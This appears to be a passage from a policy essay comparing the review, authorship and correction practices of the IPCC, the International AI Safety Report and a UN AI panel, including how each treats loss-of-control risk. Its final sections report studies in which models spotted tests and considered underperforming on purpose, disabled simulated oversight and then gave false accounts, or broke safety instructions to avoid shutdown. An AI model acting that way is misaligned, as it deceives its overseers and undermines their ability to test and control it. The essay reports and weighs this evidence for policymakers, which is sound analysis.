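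Authors must reply in writing to every comment from the first two rounds. When the final report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies. Reviewers made 206,478 comments on the main reports of the cycle that ended in 2023. The volume on mitigation, or ways to limit climate change, drew 59,212 of them, including 4,954 from governments in the last round. A reply can be as short as "noted", but a reviewer who feels dismissed can point to the published exchange, and so can anyone who later finds a mistake.

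Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), each chapter also has two to four review editors, who cannot be its authors or reviewers. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantial comment, and they report in writing to the governments' meeting. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. An outsider's objection can therefore reach readers even if no author shares it, whereas only a member can write a dissent note.

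Governments then "approve" the summary line by line but only "accept" the chapters, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a second fact sheet. Accepting the chapters means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through the wording.

### Berlin, April 2014

The best-known dispute over approval concerned the 2014 summary on mitigation. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), delegates from 107 governments spent six days in Berlin, and the chairs used a graphic meter to compare the number of words covered with the time used.

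The draft contained graphs that grouped countries by region or income. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared it with the approved version and found that the approved version left out three figures and ten graph panels of this kind. According to RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, one of the graphs showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, had risen over the previous ten years while those of rich countries had levelled off.

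The head of Bolivia's delegation said developing countries worried that such graphs would help industrialised countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change, reopen the question of who should bear the cost. The comments published by the IPCC include the more technical objection that countries move between income groups as they get richer, so a group's emissions in one decade are not strictly comparable with its emissions in another. This is fair, but a footnote could have dealt with it.

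Governments also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had been mainly responsible for it. Stavins (2014) published his letter to the chairs about what had happened in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* He wrote in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had deleted passages that conflicted with their positions in the climate negotiations, and had not questioned the science. In the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), the chairs thanked him and called his questions relevant and important.

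Berlin was unusual. Mach and her colleagues examined eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 cycles, and all of them grew between the draft that governments received and the final text, by 17% to 53%. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27%. In the one summary they followed change by change, on the effects of climate change, scientists made 598 of the 886 revisions before the meeting began. Christopher Field, who had co-chaired the work on that summary and was one of Mach's co-authors, told the Associated Press that scientists can move findings in or out of a summary but governments can only take them out (*UN climate report balances science and politics*, 2014). This is compatible with the summaries growing, because a summary can gain explanations and caveats while losing findings.

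The losses are concentrated because any government can block a sentence by holding out. If each of the 107 governments in Berlin had an independent 1% chance of refusing a given sentence to the end, the sentence would survive only about a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.34). Most of the text survives, so on most sentences hardly any government cares enough to block agreement. The sentences that are lost tend to be ones from which a reader could work out which countries should do more.

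Scientists can sometimes protect such a statement by preparing for objections. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the "carbon budget", the idea that total emissions of carbon dioxide largely determine how much the planet warms. *Changing climate change*, a study of that idea's history, describes how the chapter's authors had heard rumours of the opposition and written with it in mind. The carbon budget stayed in the summary, though it was the last part to win approval.

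Governments also influence the text before they meet, by commenting on drafts. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tracked how authors handled governments' comments on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation volume. On average, authors changed the text in response to 31% of comments and deleted something in response to 8%. They were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, since governments fund research and fill prestigious posts, but authors may also find their own government's reasoning familiar. The favouritism disappeared when Crippa and Bayer surveyed 225 IPCC authors and randomly varied which government a comment was attributed to. They think this is because each author in the experiment had to decide alone, without a team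 or a full report to justify the choice.

### What approval buys

Despite these drawbacks, the IPCC's process gets governments to formally endorse the science. A minister can't easily tell her parliament that she never accepted a summary's findings if her officials agreed to every sentence of it, and negotiators from rival countries can start from the same text.

Approving a summary binds governments only loosely, though. It makes rejecting the findings later more embarrassing, but some governments mind that less than others. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

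Material that governments cut from the summary usually remains in the chapters, as the Berlin graphs did. RealClimate's contributors were nearly right to argue that scientists can write freely there because governments may not intervene. However, the IPCC's rules may require authors to alter the chapters afterwards to make them consistent with the approved summary. The authors must list those changes in writing, so readers can at least check them.

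### Discretion in the AI assessments

Review of the International AI Safety Report is shorter and more private. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts of the 2026 edition to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. They also thank about 70 informal reviewers by name, including the labour economist David Autor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027".

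This is a wide range of reviewers for an annual report. However, at least five of the civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ people who wrote the report. The writers and reviewers may have been different people, but Bengio and colleagues describe no equivalent of the review editors, who would have kept the two roles separate.

The writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate" and judge for themselves what is appropriate. For the first two publications, the UK government gave the Chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership, while he kept ultimate responsibility. They don't explain what happens if the writers disagree, but presumably the Chair still decides.

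In its rules, the UK government asked the Secretariat, the report's administrative staff, to collate the panel's comments. It also called for an open process, but did not require anyone to publish the comments or answer them. The 2026 edition names the reviewers but does not include their comments or the writers' replies, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a company persuaded the writers to soften a sentence.

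Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI state that they exercised "full discretion over the inclusion of the content", and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Tucker and colleagues had called it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's work as they do the IPCC's summaries. It now seems fairly clear that they cannot, at least on paper.

It's harder to tell who checked the Panel's draft. Members may consult outside experts informally, but the contents page of their report has no list of reviewers. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish the evidence that people submit and its responses to expert feedback. Oweke explains in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the governments that created the Panel couldn't agree on detailed rules of procedure, so the Panel could decide to do this itself.

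| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comments on drafts | Any expert who registers, and governments | Specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Outside experts, informally |
| Do readers see comments and replies? | Yes | Not in the report | Not in the report |
| Who settles the summary | Governments, line by line | The writers, under the Chair | The members |
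| Who settles the chapters | The authors, if governments accept the result | The writers, under the Chair | The members |

The Panel did not have time to copy the IPCC's review process. Two rounds of review at the IPCC's usual eight weeks each would have taken 16 weeks, and the members first met only about 18 weeks before they had to present their report.

### Which views each design loses

Government approval tends to remove claims that embarrass a particular country, however many scientists support them. In July, the UN Panel's members wrote that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China 15%. They also wrote that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Every government would be very unlikely to approve the statement about authoritarian capture, and the computing figures are the kind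 of comparison that delegates cut in Berlin. Experts who study the power of states and companies would lose the most from government approval.

A chair's discretion tends to remove views that the chair and the writers find unconvincing. Bengio takes loss of control very seriously, so sceptics such as LeCun have the most obvious reason to worry, though he may make a special effort to be fair to them, as his choice of Kapoor and Narayanan suggests. Groups with no one on the writing team may also have their views left out. A country without a writer on Bengio's team can comment only through its nominee, if it has one. But Crippa and Bayer found that even St Lucia, which has few or no IPCC authors, had a high share of its comments on the climate summary accepted.

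The material cut from IPCC drafts can at least be traced. Mach and her colleagues could count the missing figures, and Stavins could show what his section had looked like before the cuts. If Bengio's writers rejected a good objection, only they and the reviewer would know.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that AI needs both designs. It recommended a broad UN report that would address governments' priorities over several years, and a separate, faster assessment of the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. It warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN could dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that governments confer. The UN then created a Panel very close to the kind Carnegie had warned against. The content on risk has not been diluted so far, since critics complain that the Panel gives catastrophic risk too much attention. The concern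 about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because governments only appointed the members and can easily ignore the findings.

For now, letting experts decide the final text suits AI better than requiring governments to approve it. The companies that build the most advanced systems are concentrated in the United States and China, and an approval rule would let either government strike out a sentence about those companies. When American officials declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio could still publish it. Under a consensus rule, he would have had to bargain with them first.

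But readers can judge how the writers used their discretion only if there is a record of it, and publishing comments and replies would take less work than it sounds. If 150 reviewers sent 20 comments each, replying to all 3,000 at five minutes apiece would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. Companies might hold back if they knew that rivals would read their comments. The writers could let them mark trade secrets as confidential, and print a note that a company had made a comment that could not be published.

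The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested another easy safeguard to the UN, releasing working groups' reports publicly as preliminary drafts and finalising them later. The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until the end, because unfinished text may contain errors that others would quote. Letting outsiders see drafts early is probably worth that risk in a field where findings go out of date within months.

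### The glaciers

Even a long review can miss a mistake. In 2007, an IPCC chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers that size would take centuries to melt. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

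Reviewers had nearly caught the error. In the published comments, one expert doubted the claim for the largest glaciers of the Karakoram range, and the Japanese government asked how certain the authors were. The authors kept the date. Line-by-line approval didn't catch the error either, because it covered the summary and the claim was only in a chapter.

The error emerged soon after hackers released climate scientists' private emails, and the two affairs badly damaged trust in the IPCC. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* links them to several changes in the IPCC's procedures. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to investigate. In August 2010 the council reported that applying the existing review rules more strictly would have reduced such errors, and it urged review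 editors to use their authority. It also recommended a consistent way of describing uncertainty and a plan for responding to crises.

In 2011, governments adopted a procedure for correcting errors in IPCC reports. Anyone can report an error to the IPCC's staff. If the authors agree, they write a correction, with help from outside experts if they need it. If they disagree, a small group examines the claim, and a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the report can then examine it too. If the disagreement remains, the IPCC's chair signs a "contested erratum" saying that the dispute will have to wait for the next assessment.

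An AI panel could copy nearly all of this, and the contested erratum would suit it especially well. But the IPCC limits its erratum procedure to mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, which excludes new knowledge and changes of opinion. That would rule out most corrections to an AI report, which usually goes wrong because the world changes after the writers finish.

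### Keeping up with AI

Bengio faced this problem before his first full edition was out. The writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, and the report appeared on 29 January 2025. In his signed note at the front, he wrote that o3's test results suggested progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he advised readers to read the risk assessments knowing that AI had become more capable since the writing ended. He added that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects.

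An IPCC chair could not have added this note, because IPCC authors may not cite blogs, social media or broadcasts, and OpenAI had announced o3 in an online video. The drawback was that Bengio relied on a company's early figures, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower on some of the same tests. But he was right about the direction of change. The note was also plainly one person's judgement, so readers would not mistake it for something that 96 contributors had agreed.

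In 2025 Bengio began issuing "key updates" between editions, explaining that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they implied for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

The 2026 edition opens with a page of key developments since the previous one. One is that testing models before release had become harder, because models had become better at telling a test from real use. The page is useful, but it covers changes in the world and doesn't list which of the 2025 edition's judgements the writers had abandoned. An official who had based a policy on a 2025 judgement would have to compare two long documents to find out whether it had been dropped.

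The UN Panel's members promised to update their July report through the year and to publish thematic briefs, with likely subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Their first brief, in September, was instead about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The members were right to react to events, but speed makes review harder. The two research groups that disagreed about the cause of that incident could have debated it in comments on a draft.

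According to CADE, the Panel's first full annual report should inform the UN's meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. The Panel's members could begin it by listing the sentences from July 2026 that they would no longer write, with the reason for each. The list would presumably include the best score on FrontierMath, which has risen since July.

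## Authorship, credit and responsibility

When a sentence in a paper turns out to be wrong, readers usually look among the authors for the person responsible. This works for a paper with one author, but on a physics paper with thousands, a name may mean only that someone once helped to calibrate the detector. AI assessments have far fewer contributors, but it is just as hard to know what a famous scientist's name on one of them means.

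### Everyone on every paper

ATLAS and CMS list every qualified member as an author of every physics paper, in alphabetical order. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Large Hadron Collider/ATLAS at CERN* (2008) counted 2,926 authors from 169 institutions on the paper describing the ATLAS detector. Alphabetical order put G. Aad first on that paper, and he has since been first author of hundreds more.

ATLAS requires newcomers to spend a qualifying year in the collaboration before they become authors, including at least 80 working days on shared jobs such as calibrating part of the detector or maintaining software. This stops physicists from skipping the construction work and arriving in time for the discoveries. For *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, Birnholtz (2008) interviewed 32 people from ATLAS and CMS in 2004. Some said that in practice an institute could earn places on the author list for its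 staff, and that senior researchers were working on the detector so that younger colleagues could sign papers later.

In "Rights or Rewards?" (2003), the historian Mario Biagioli studied the authorship rules at CDF. He contrasted biomedical journals, which treat authorship as recognition of original ideas, with physicists, who treat it as a reward for labour. One of Birnholtz's interviewees defended the physicists' view by describing someone who had spent a year of his life making sure that "a bolt is in the right place".

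Any member can leave the author list, as the doubters at CDF and OPERA did. One physicist told Birnholtz that he had read all but two of the 250 papers that carried his name, and those two were in Russian. He had withdrawn from one prominent paper because he couldn't have defended it in a seminar as well as the people who had made the claim. But most of those interviewed admitted to being authors of papers they had not read. Members are listed by default, so a name on the list is weak evidence that the person believes the result.

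ATLAS and CMS took the practice furthest in May 2015, when they combined their data to measure the mass of the Higgs boson more precisely. Their paper had 5,154 authors, and names and institutes filled 24 of its 33 pages. Elephant in the Lab's *How many authors does it really need to write a paper?* put the text at about 1.1 words per author. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote writes in *What's the Point of Authors?* that some of the authors had died before publication and many others had not read the paper.

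### What credit rests on

A university hiring committee can learn almost nothing about an individual from a list like that. When Birnholtz looked up 20 of his interviewees in a physics database, their median number of papers was about 105 and the highest was 603. Committees therefore rely on evidence the public rarely sees, including internal notes signed by the few people who did an analysis, the talks a physicist has given for the collaboration, and above all letters of reference.

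Peter Galison's "The Collective Author" (2003) describes how collaborations regulate who may sign and who may speak for them, so that hundreds of people can present a result as one group. Conference talks are among the few occasions when one member stands out. The head of one experiment told Birnholtz that members gave more than 100 talks a year and that he tried to choose speakers who deserved the opportunity.

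Informal credit depends on being noticed. One woman told Birnholtz that she had finished her part of the detector on time, while the man officially in charge had come to the lab only to borrow screwdrivers. The author list treated them both the same. Symmetry's *Credit where credit due* reports that in a 2006 survey of BaBar, an experiment in California, 58% of 235 members wanted to change the alphabetical list in some way. Of the 48 graduate students who replied, 73% were unhappy with it.

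This system also affects who speaks up. A young physicist who finds a flaw in a popular analysis risks annoying the people who will write her recommendation letters, and the author list will not show that she was right.

Shared authorship also inflates the usual measures of success, because every author is credited with the full citation impact of the work. Thelwall (2019), in *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research*, identified 3,927 groups of at least 20 people who regularly publish together. On a measure that limits the influence of a few very highly cited papers, their work had almost twice the world average citation impact. The high impact itself may simply reflect good research done with expensive equipment.

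A physicist who joined CMS in autumn 2011 went from 2 papers to 149 in about 15 months, and his h-index rose from 0 to 32 (Tawfik 2018, *Calibrated Fair Measures of Measure*). An h-index of 32 means that 32 of his papers had at least 32 citations each. The inventor of the index considered an h-index of 20 after a 20-year career a mark of success.

Tawfik proposes multiplying such measures by n/N, where N is the size of the collaboration and n is the number of people who could really have worked together on a paper. With 3,000 members and a team of ten, the physicist's 32 would fall to about 0.1. This is as unfair as the original figure, because it denies nearly all credit to the people who built the detector. No formula can work out who did what from an alphabetical list. Giffoni, Colnot and Sirtori (2024), in *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity*, cite a study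 of Italian space research in which scientists were counted as producing 4.0 papers a year if each author got full credit, and 1.1 if the authors shared it.

### The Russian institutes

An author list also shows who is willing to be named alongside whom. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some members of the LHC collaborations objected to sharing a list with Russian state institutes, some of whose leaders had publicly supported the war. Others thought it wrong to punish Russian colleagues, several of whom had opposed the war. For about a year, the collaborations posted new papers online under their collective names, without individual authors, and did not publish them in journals.

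In 2023, the collaborations at CERN settled a dispute over how their papers should list physicists from Russian and Belarusian institutes. The physicists kept their names on the papers, but a note that their institute had a cooperation agreement with CERN replaced the institute's name. The physics itself was not in dispute. A body that needs every member's signature lets any member delay a finding for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and an AI panel with members from rival countries would be especially exposed to this. The International AI Safety Report avoids the problem because nobody signs it.

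### Who answers for an error?

The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg think that the largest collaborations have no author. "Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research" (2018) starts with the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who produced huge mathematical tables in the 1790s by dividing the work among dozens of people, including unemployed hairdressers, who only had to add and subtract. The three philosophers argue that Prony was still the author, because he controlled the method and could defend or correct the tables.

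Nobody at ATLAS, in a multi-hospital drug trial or on a climate modelling team is in Prony's position. Specialists in different places make choices that their colleagues cannot fully check, including how much risk of error to accept. If the result is wrong, each of them can answer only for a part. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg think an author must be able to vouch for the whole work, and they conclude that no individual or group can do so in these projects.

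Medical journals have the strictest rule on who counts as an author. Their editors' committee requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for all of it. The committee has good reason to be strict, since companies have paid unnamed writers to produce medical papers. But hardly any of the 5,154 Higgs authors could meet all four conditions. Habgood-Coote points out that a paper has no authors under this rule if its team divides the work thoroughly enough.

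In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel suggested replacing authors with contributors, who did the work, and guarantors, who take responsibility for the whole, so that readers would know whom to ask. But a guarantor can't honestly promise that everything in a long report is true. If the report makes 200 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A guarantor can more sensibly promise that competent people checked each claim and that someone will correct the mistakes.

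K. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, argues that the group itself can be the author. Physicists do something close to this, and it gives a collaboration a reason to maintain the internal review that protects its reputation. But nobody can dismiss a collaboration, and after OPERA's mistake about neutrinos, two of its leaders resigned.

Habgood-Coote would abolish authors and divide their functions among four roles. Contributors get credit for their labour, writers answer for the text's consistency and sincerity, a spokesperson handles criticism and decides on retractions, and a guarantor vouches for the claims. His own paper names 41 contributors, including himself, but he alone fills the other three roles. The scheme solves a problem that the others leave open, because someone who worked on a study but doesn't believe its conclusion can be listed only as a contributor. He accepts that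 a collaboration like ATLAS might have to go without a guarantor. That would also be useful to readers, who would know that nobody vouches for the whole paper.

### The AI reports' contributors

The International AI Safety Report already gives its contributors different roles, and the 2026 edition has more of them than earlier ones.

| Role in 2026 | Number | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Led the project and has "ultimate responsibility" |
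| Lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | 2, 3 and 4 | Wrote the report with the writing group |
| Writing group | 24 | Wrote the report with the writers above |
| Advisers to the Chair | 2 | Helped with planning, then became consultants |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Reviewed the combined draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 32 countries and organisations | Gave technical feedback |
| Companies and civil society groups | 18 and about 30 | Reviewed the combined draft |
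| Informal reviewers | About 70 | Commented |
| Secretariat | 14 | Administration |

Readers can learn much more from the 2026 edition's contributor list than from an alphabetical list of 5,154 names, but they can't learn who wrote what. The edition has three main chapters and three chapter leads, and the list doesn't show who led which chapter. The 24 members of the writing group include specialists in biology, hacking and labour markets, and readers have to guess which of them worked on loss of control.

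Bengio stated in the 2024 disclaimer that the report did not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it, and he repeated this in 2025. Taken literally, this is odd, since he presumably agreed with most of a text whose development he had overseen. Bengio and colleagues changed the wording in 2026 to "does not necessarily represent", which is more accurate but leaves open how much of the report a given contributor agrees with.

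All three disclaimers give the Chair ultimate responsibility. A person can accept responsibility for a text without believing every line, as newspaper editors do. In Habgood-Coote's terms, Bengio is closer to a spokesperson than to a guarantor. He can answer for the choice of writers and for corrections, but nobody is expert enough to vouch for passages on both viruses and wages. This is the problem Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg describe, and it arises even for a report short enough for one person to read in a weekend.

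Readers who find a mistake also have less guidance on whom to contact. In 2025 Bengio asked them to send questions about the content to both the Scientific Lead and the Secretariat. The 2026 edition has no Scientific Lead and gives only the Secretariat's address.

### What a famous name is worth

Hinton, Narayanan and Russell are all senior advisers to the 2026 edition, although they disagree about how serious the danger is. The role therefore doesn't show what an adviser thinks about loss of control. It does show that they were willing to be associated with the project and had a chance to comment on the draft.

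An expert's name on a report's list of contributors is weak evidence that she agrees with its main findings. Suppose she would accept the role 90% of the time if she agreed with them and 60% of the time if she didn't, because she wanted to improve them. By Bayes' theorem, seeing her name multiplies the odds that she agrees by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who started at 50% should move only to 60%. Now suppose contributors could sign the findings separately, and she would sign 80% of the time if she agreed and 5% of the time if she didn't. Her signature would multiply the odds by 16 and move the reader from 50% to 94%. The percentages are invented, but a voluntary signature should be stronger evidence of agreement than a role that people accept for many reasons.

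Contributors lend their reputation to the report without having to defend it, which affects their incentive to raise objections. A writer who argues for weeks over a misleading sentence is listed the same way as one who never objects, and the disclaimer protects both if the sentence turns out to be wrong.

### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to print who wrote what. CERN doesn't record who worked on each paper, but a report with 33 writers could do so in half a page. Bengio has already added notes to individual names, for example to show that Paul Christiano advised him in 2024 only before joining the US AI Safety Institute. Journals have a standard vocabulary called CRediT, which lists 14 kinds of contribution, such as analysis and supervision. It records credit but not responsibility. Still, a writer who expects questions about a passage will check it more carefully and object sooner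 to an edit that weakens it. Her colleagues may speak up less, though, since she would be blamed for a mistake.

Signatures by section go further, because people who sign would be stating that they accept the text. The IPCC goes part of the way by naming each chapter's authors. A writer who can refuse to sign has some power over her co-writers, who must answer her objection or explain her missing name. This gives her a good reason to object early. But writers may also weaken the text until everyone can sign. Galison and colleagues note that papers with more authors tend to make more cautious claims, which is a reason to ask for five signatures on a section rather than 33. If the Chair gives the loss-of-control section to five people who already agree, their unanimous signatures will be little evidence of wider agreement.

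When an expert panel publishes a vote on each key finding, members can't agree by staying silent, and those who doubt a finding vote against it instead of writing a dissent note. The US Food and Drug Administration holds published votes among the outside experts who advise it on new medicines. Members used to vote one after another, so later voters knew what earlier ones had chosen. Since about 2007 they have voted at the same time, after which officials read out each person's vote and members explain their reasons.

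When an AI panel votes on a claim, it should offer a third option, besides agree and disagree, for members who don't feel qualified to judge. Suppose the UN Panel's 40 members voted on their warning about safeguards, and 24 agreed, 5 disagreed and 11 said they couldn't judge. Readers would learn that 83% of those who felt able to judge accepted the claim, and that over a quarter of the panel had taken it on trust.

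Publishing voters' names would put pressure on people who hesitate to sign dissent notes, such as government nominees. The vote should therefore go to Bengio's writers and senior advisers, who take part as individuals, rather than to his advisory panel, whose members governments nominate. Each of the 57 writers and advisers could vote on ten key findings in about twenty minutes. Publishing only the totals would protect them, but nobody could then ask a voter to explain.

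The last remedy is a right to opt out without penalty. Physicists have this right and lose little by using it, because a physicist who leaves one paper still has hundreds of others. A writer who took her name off the International AI Safety Report would lose the credit for a year's work. An AI panel should therefore let her keep her credit when she withdraws her endorsement, for example by adding a note beside her name that she doesn't support a particular section. The note should point to her reasons. Habgood-Coote's separation of contributors from guarantors allows such partial endorsement.

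A writer may also fear that a public objection will hurt her chances of being invited back. Of the 29 writers of the 2025 edition, 13 wrote for the next one. There are many harmless explanations for this turnover, such as a narrower scope or a new job, but she can't know in advance whether an objection would matter. The UN Panel's three-year terms protect its members better. A chair who picks a new team for each edition could reassure writers by inviting some of them for two editions at once, before anyone knows who will object.

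## Testing the reports on one contested risk

Readers can check how much of the writers' disagreement appears in an assessment, even though they can't see the discussions behind it. Loss of control is a good subject for this check because experts disagree deeply about it and four international reports covered it between May 2024 and July 2026. Bengio and colleagues covered it in section 4.2.3 of the interim report and section 2.2.3 of the January 2025 edition, then rewrote the account for section 2.2.2 of the 2026 edition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered it in its July 2026 report, mainly in the executive summary and sections 2.6 and 3.4.

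A minister deciding whether to require safety tests could ask the same five questions of each report. The table gives the answers, with some supporting quotations.

| Question | May 2024 (4.2.3) | January 2025 (2.2.3) | February 2026 (2.2.2) | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a probability or a range? | No. Views run from "implausible" to "likely" | No, but the necessary capabilities are "unlikely" to arrive soon without extremely rapid progress | No. "Uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | No. The risk "grows significantly" (2.6) |
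| Can readers tell how many experts hold each view? | No. "Some", "others" and "some" | No. "Some", "some" and "some" | No. "Some" and "others" | No. The members don't mention rival views |
| Are there reasons on both sides? | Yes. Sceptics see "little progress" towards the systems that others fear | Yes, in the most detail. Evidence on future misalignment is "mixed" | Yes, but the sceptics get one sentence | Only for concern. There are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey (summary) |
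| Is it clear what the dispute turns on? | Yes. Whether capable agents arrive "in the medium-term" and safeguards "in time" | Yes. "Future capabilities" and "use of capabilities" | Yes. "Future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories" | No |
| Is it clear what evidence would change the assessment? | No. Researchers have no "agreed-upon methodology" | Partly. There is a list of missing studies | Partly. Nobody knows the "thresholds" that would justify mandatory action | No. Control is among the "unsolved problems" (3.4) |

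None of the four reports gives a probability, which is defensible for an event without precedent. In 2024 Bengio and his colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed way to assess the likelihood, and that scientists' opinions could not replace research. They came closest to an estimate in January 2025, when they wrote that if AI progress turned out to be extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI gaining the capabilities for loss of control within several years. If progress was slower, they wrote, AI was unlikely to gain them in that time.

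The minister could use this conditional statement to estimate an upper limit on the risk. Suppose she puts the chance of extremely rapid progress at 20% and takes "unlikely" to mean 5%. The chance that AI gains the capabilities is then at most 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%. The chance of losing control is lower, since a system may have such capabilities and never use them against people. Bengio and colleagues left the statement out in 2026 without explaining why, although theirs was the first edition to include scenarios for the pace of progress, which they could have linked it to. They also used the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for AI's capabilities but not for loss of control, though the institute had been collecting estimates of AI-caused extinction since 2022.

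The missing headcounts are harder to excuse, because a private poll of Bengio's contributors or of the UN Panel's members would have taken very little effort. The only headcount in any of the passages is in the 2024 and 2025 editions, where Bengio and his co-writers mentioned that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Neither edition has a matching figure for the sceptics.

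In 2026, Bengio and colleagues improved on the 2025 edition by citing six publications for the experts who find human extinction plausible and four for those who don't. Officials can now look up the sceptics, which they couldn't do from the corresponding sentence in 2025. But ten publications can't show how opinion is divided in a field of thousands of people.

### How well the reasons come across

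The 2025 edition has the fullest account of the argument. Much of it concerns whether misalignment, a system's tendency to act against people's intentions, will get easier or harder to prevent as AI improves. People find it harder to judge a system's work as the tasks become more complex, so their training feedback may get worse. In one experiment that Bengio cites, raters working under time pressure rewarded summaries that grew more convincing and less accurate. On the other side, training with human feedback had already greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output, and researchers were finding ways for AI to help people give better feedback.

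Bengio and his co-writers treated the mathematical case for worry in the same way. In some models, most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to evade control. Even a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. They then pointed out, as a sceptic might, that some of the key models wrongly assume every way of generalising from training is equally likely, and that nobody yet understands well what it means for a system like a chatbot to have a "goal".

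In 2026 Bengio and colleagues stated the sceptics' case more clearly and briefly than before. They wrote that sceptics expect AI never to develop the necessary capabilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first. Separating these reasons helps the minister, because safety tests matter a great deal to someone who relies on monitoring and hardly at all to someone who thinks the capabilities will never come. But they didn't explain in that sentence why anyone believes either.

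Members of the UN Panel gave only reasons for concern. In their main passage on loss of control, a paragraph of about 80 words in section 2.6, they argued that the risk "grows significantly" as AI agents get more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't reliably detect a system that hides its intentions. They later added that AI now writes much of its developers' code, which could speed up progress and make control harder still. All of this may be right, but they gave no starting level for the risk. A doubling, for example, could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 20% to 40%.

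The 80-word paragraph also has no references, although the paragraphs after it, on AI research and cybersecurity, do. Such a short passage can't cover the whole debate, but one more sentence could have mentioned it and cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the members cite elsewhere. Their list of evidence gaps doesn't include loss of control either. They present the list as examples, so the omission doesn't prove that they consider the question closed, but an official could easily read it that way.

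Even the better passages are unclear about what would change the assessment. Bengio and his co-writers list research that would help, such as studies of when alignment gets easier or harder as capabilities grow, but they don't explain how any result would change their view. It would be more useful to name one observation that would raise their concern and one that would lower it. For example, they might agree to be more concerned if independent testers found a system that evaded shutdown without being instructed to, and less concerned if such behaviour became rarer over three generations of models. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and worried experts who looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, so the exercise is feasible, though they found few that would shift anyone's view much.

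### What changed between editions

Some of the changes follow new evidence. In January 2025, Bengio and his co-writers discussed the possibility that more capable systems would behave well only while overseers are watching, which they compared to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa when its owner is home. They wrote that experiments had not yet revealed much about how likely this was.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified test prompts as tests. They reproduced reasoning text that OpenAI's o3 generated during evaluations, which included the suspicion that a task was a test and the idea of doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. By July, members of the UN Panel listed the ability to recognise tests among the problems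 that current oversight handles poorly.

Bengio and colleagues listed the developments that changed their assessment under the heading "Updates". They also reported that in one experiment, models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done, but the researchers had told them to reach their goal "at all costs". The UN Panel mentions in its summary that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown, but not what the researchers had told those systems to do, which a sceptic would ask first.

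Other changes have no stated reason. The table follows three points through the four texts.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of experts who worry mainly about severity | "Low-likelihood" risk | "Modest-likelihood" risk | "Sufficiently likely" to merit attention | Not mentioned |
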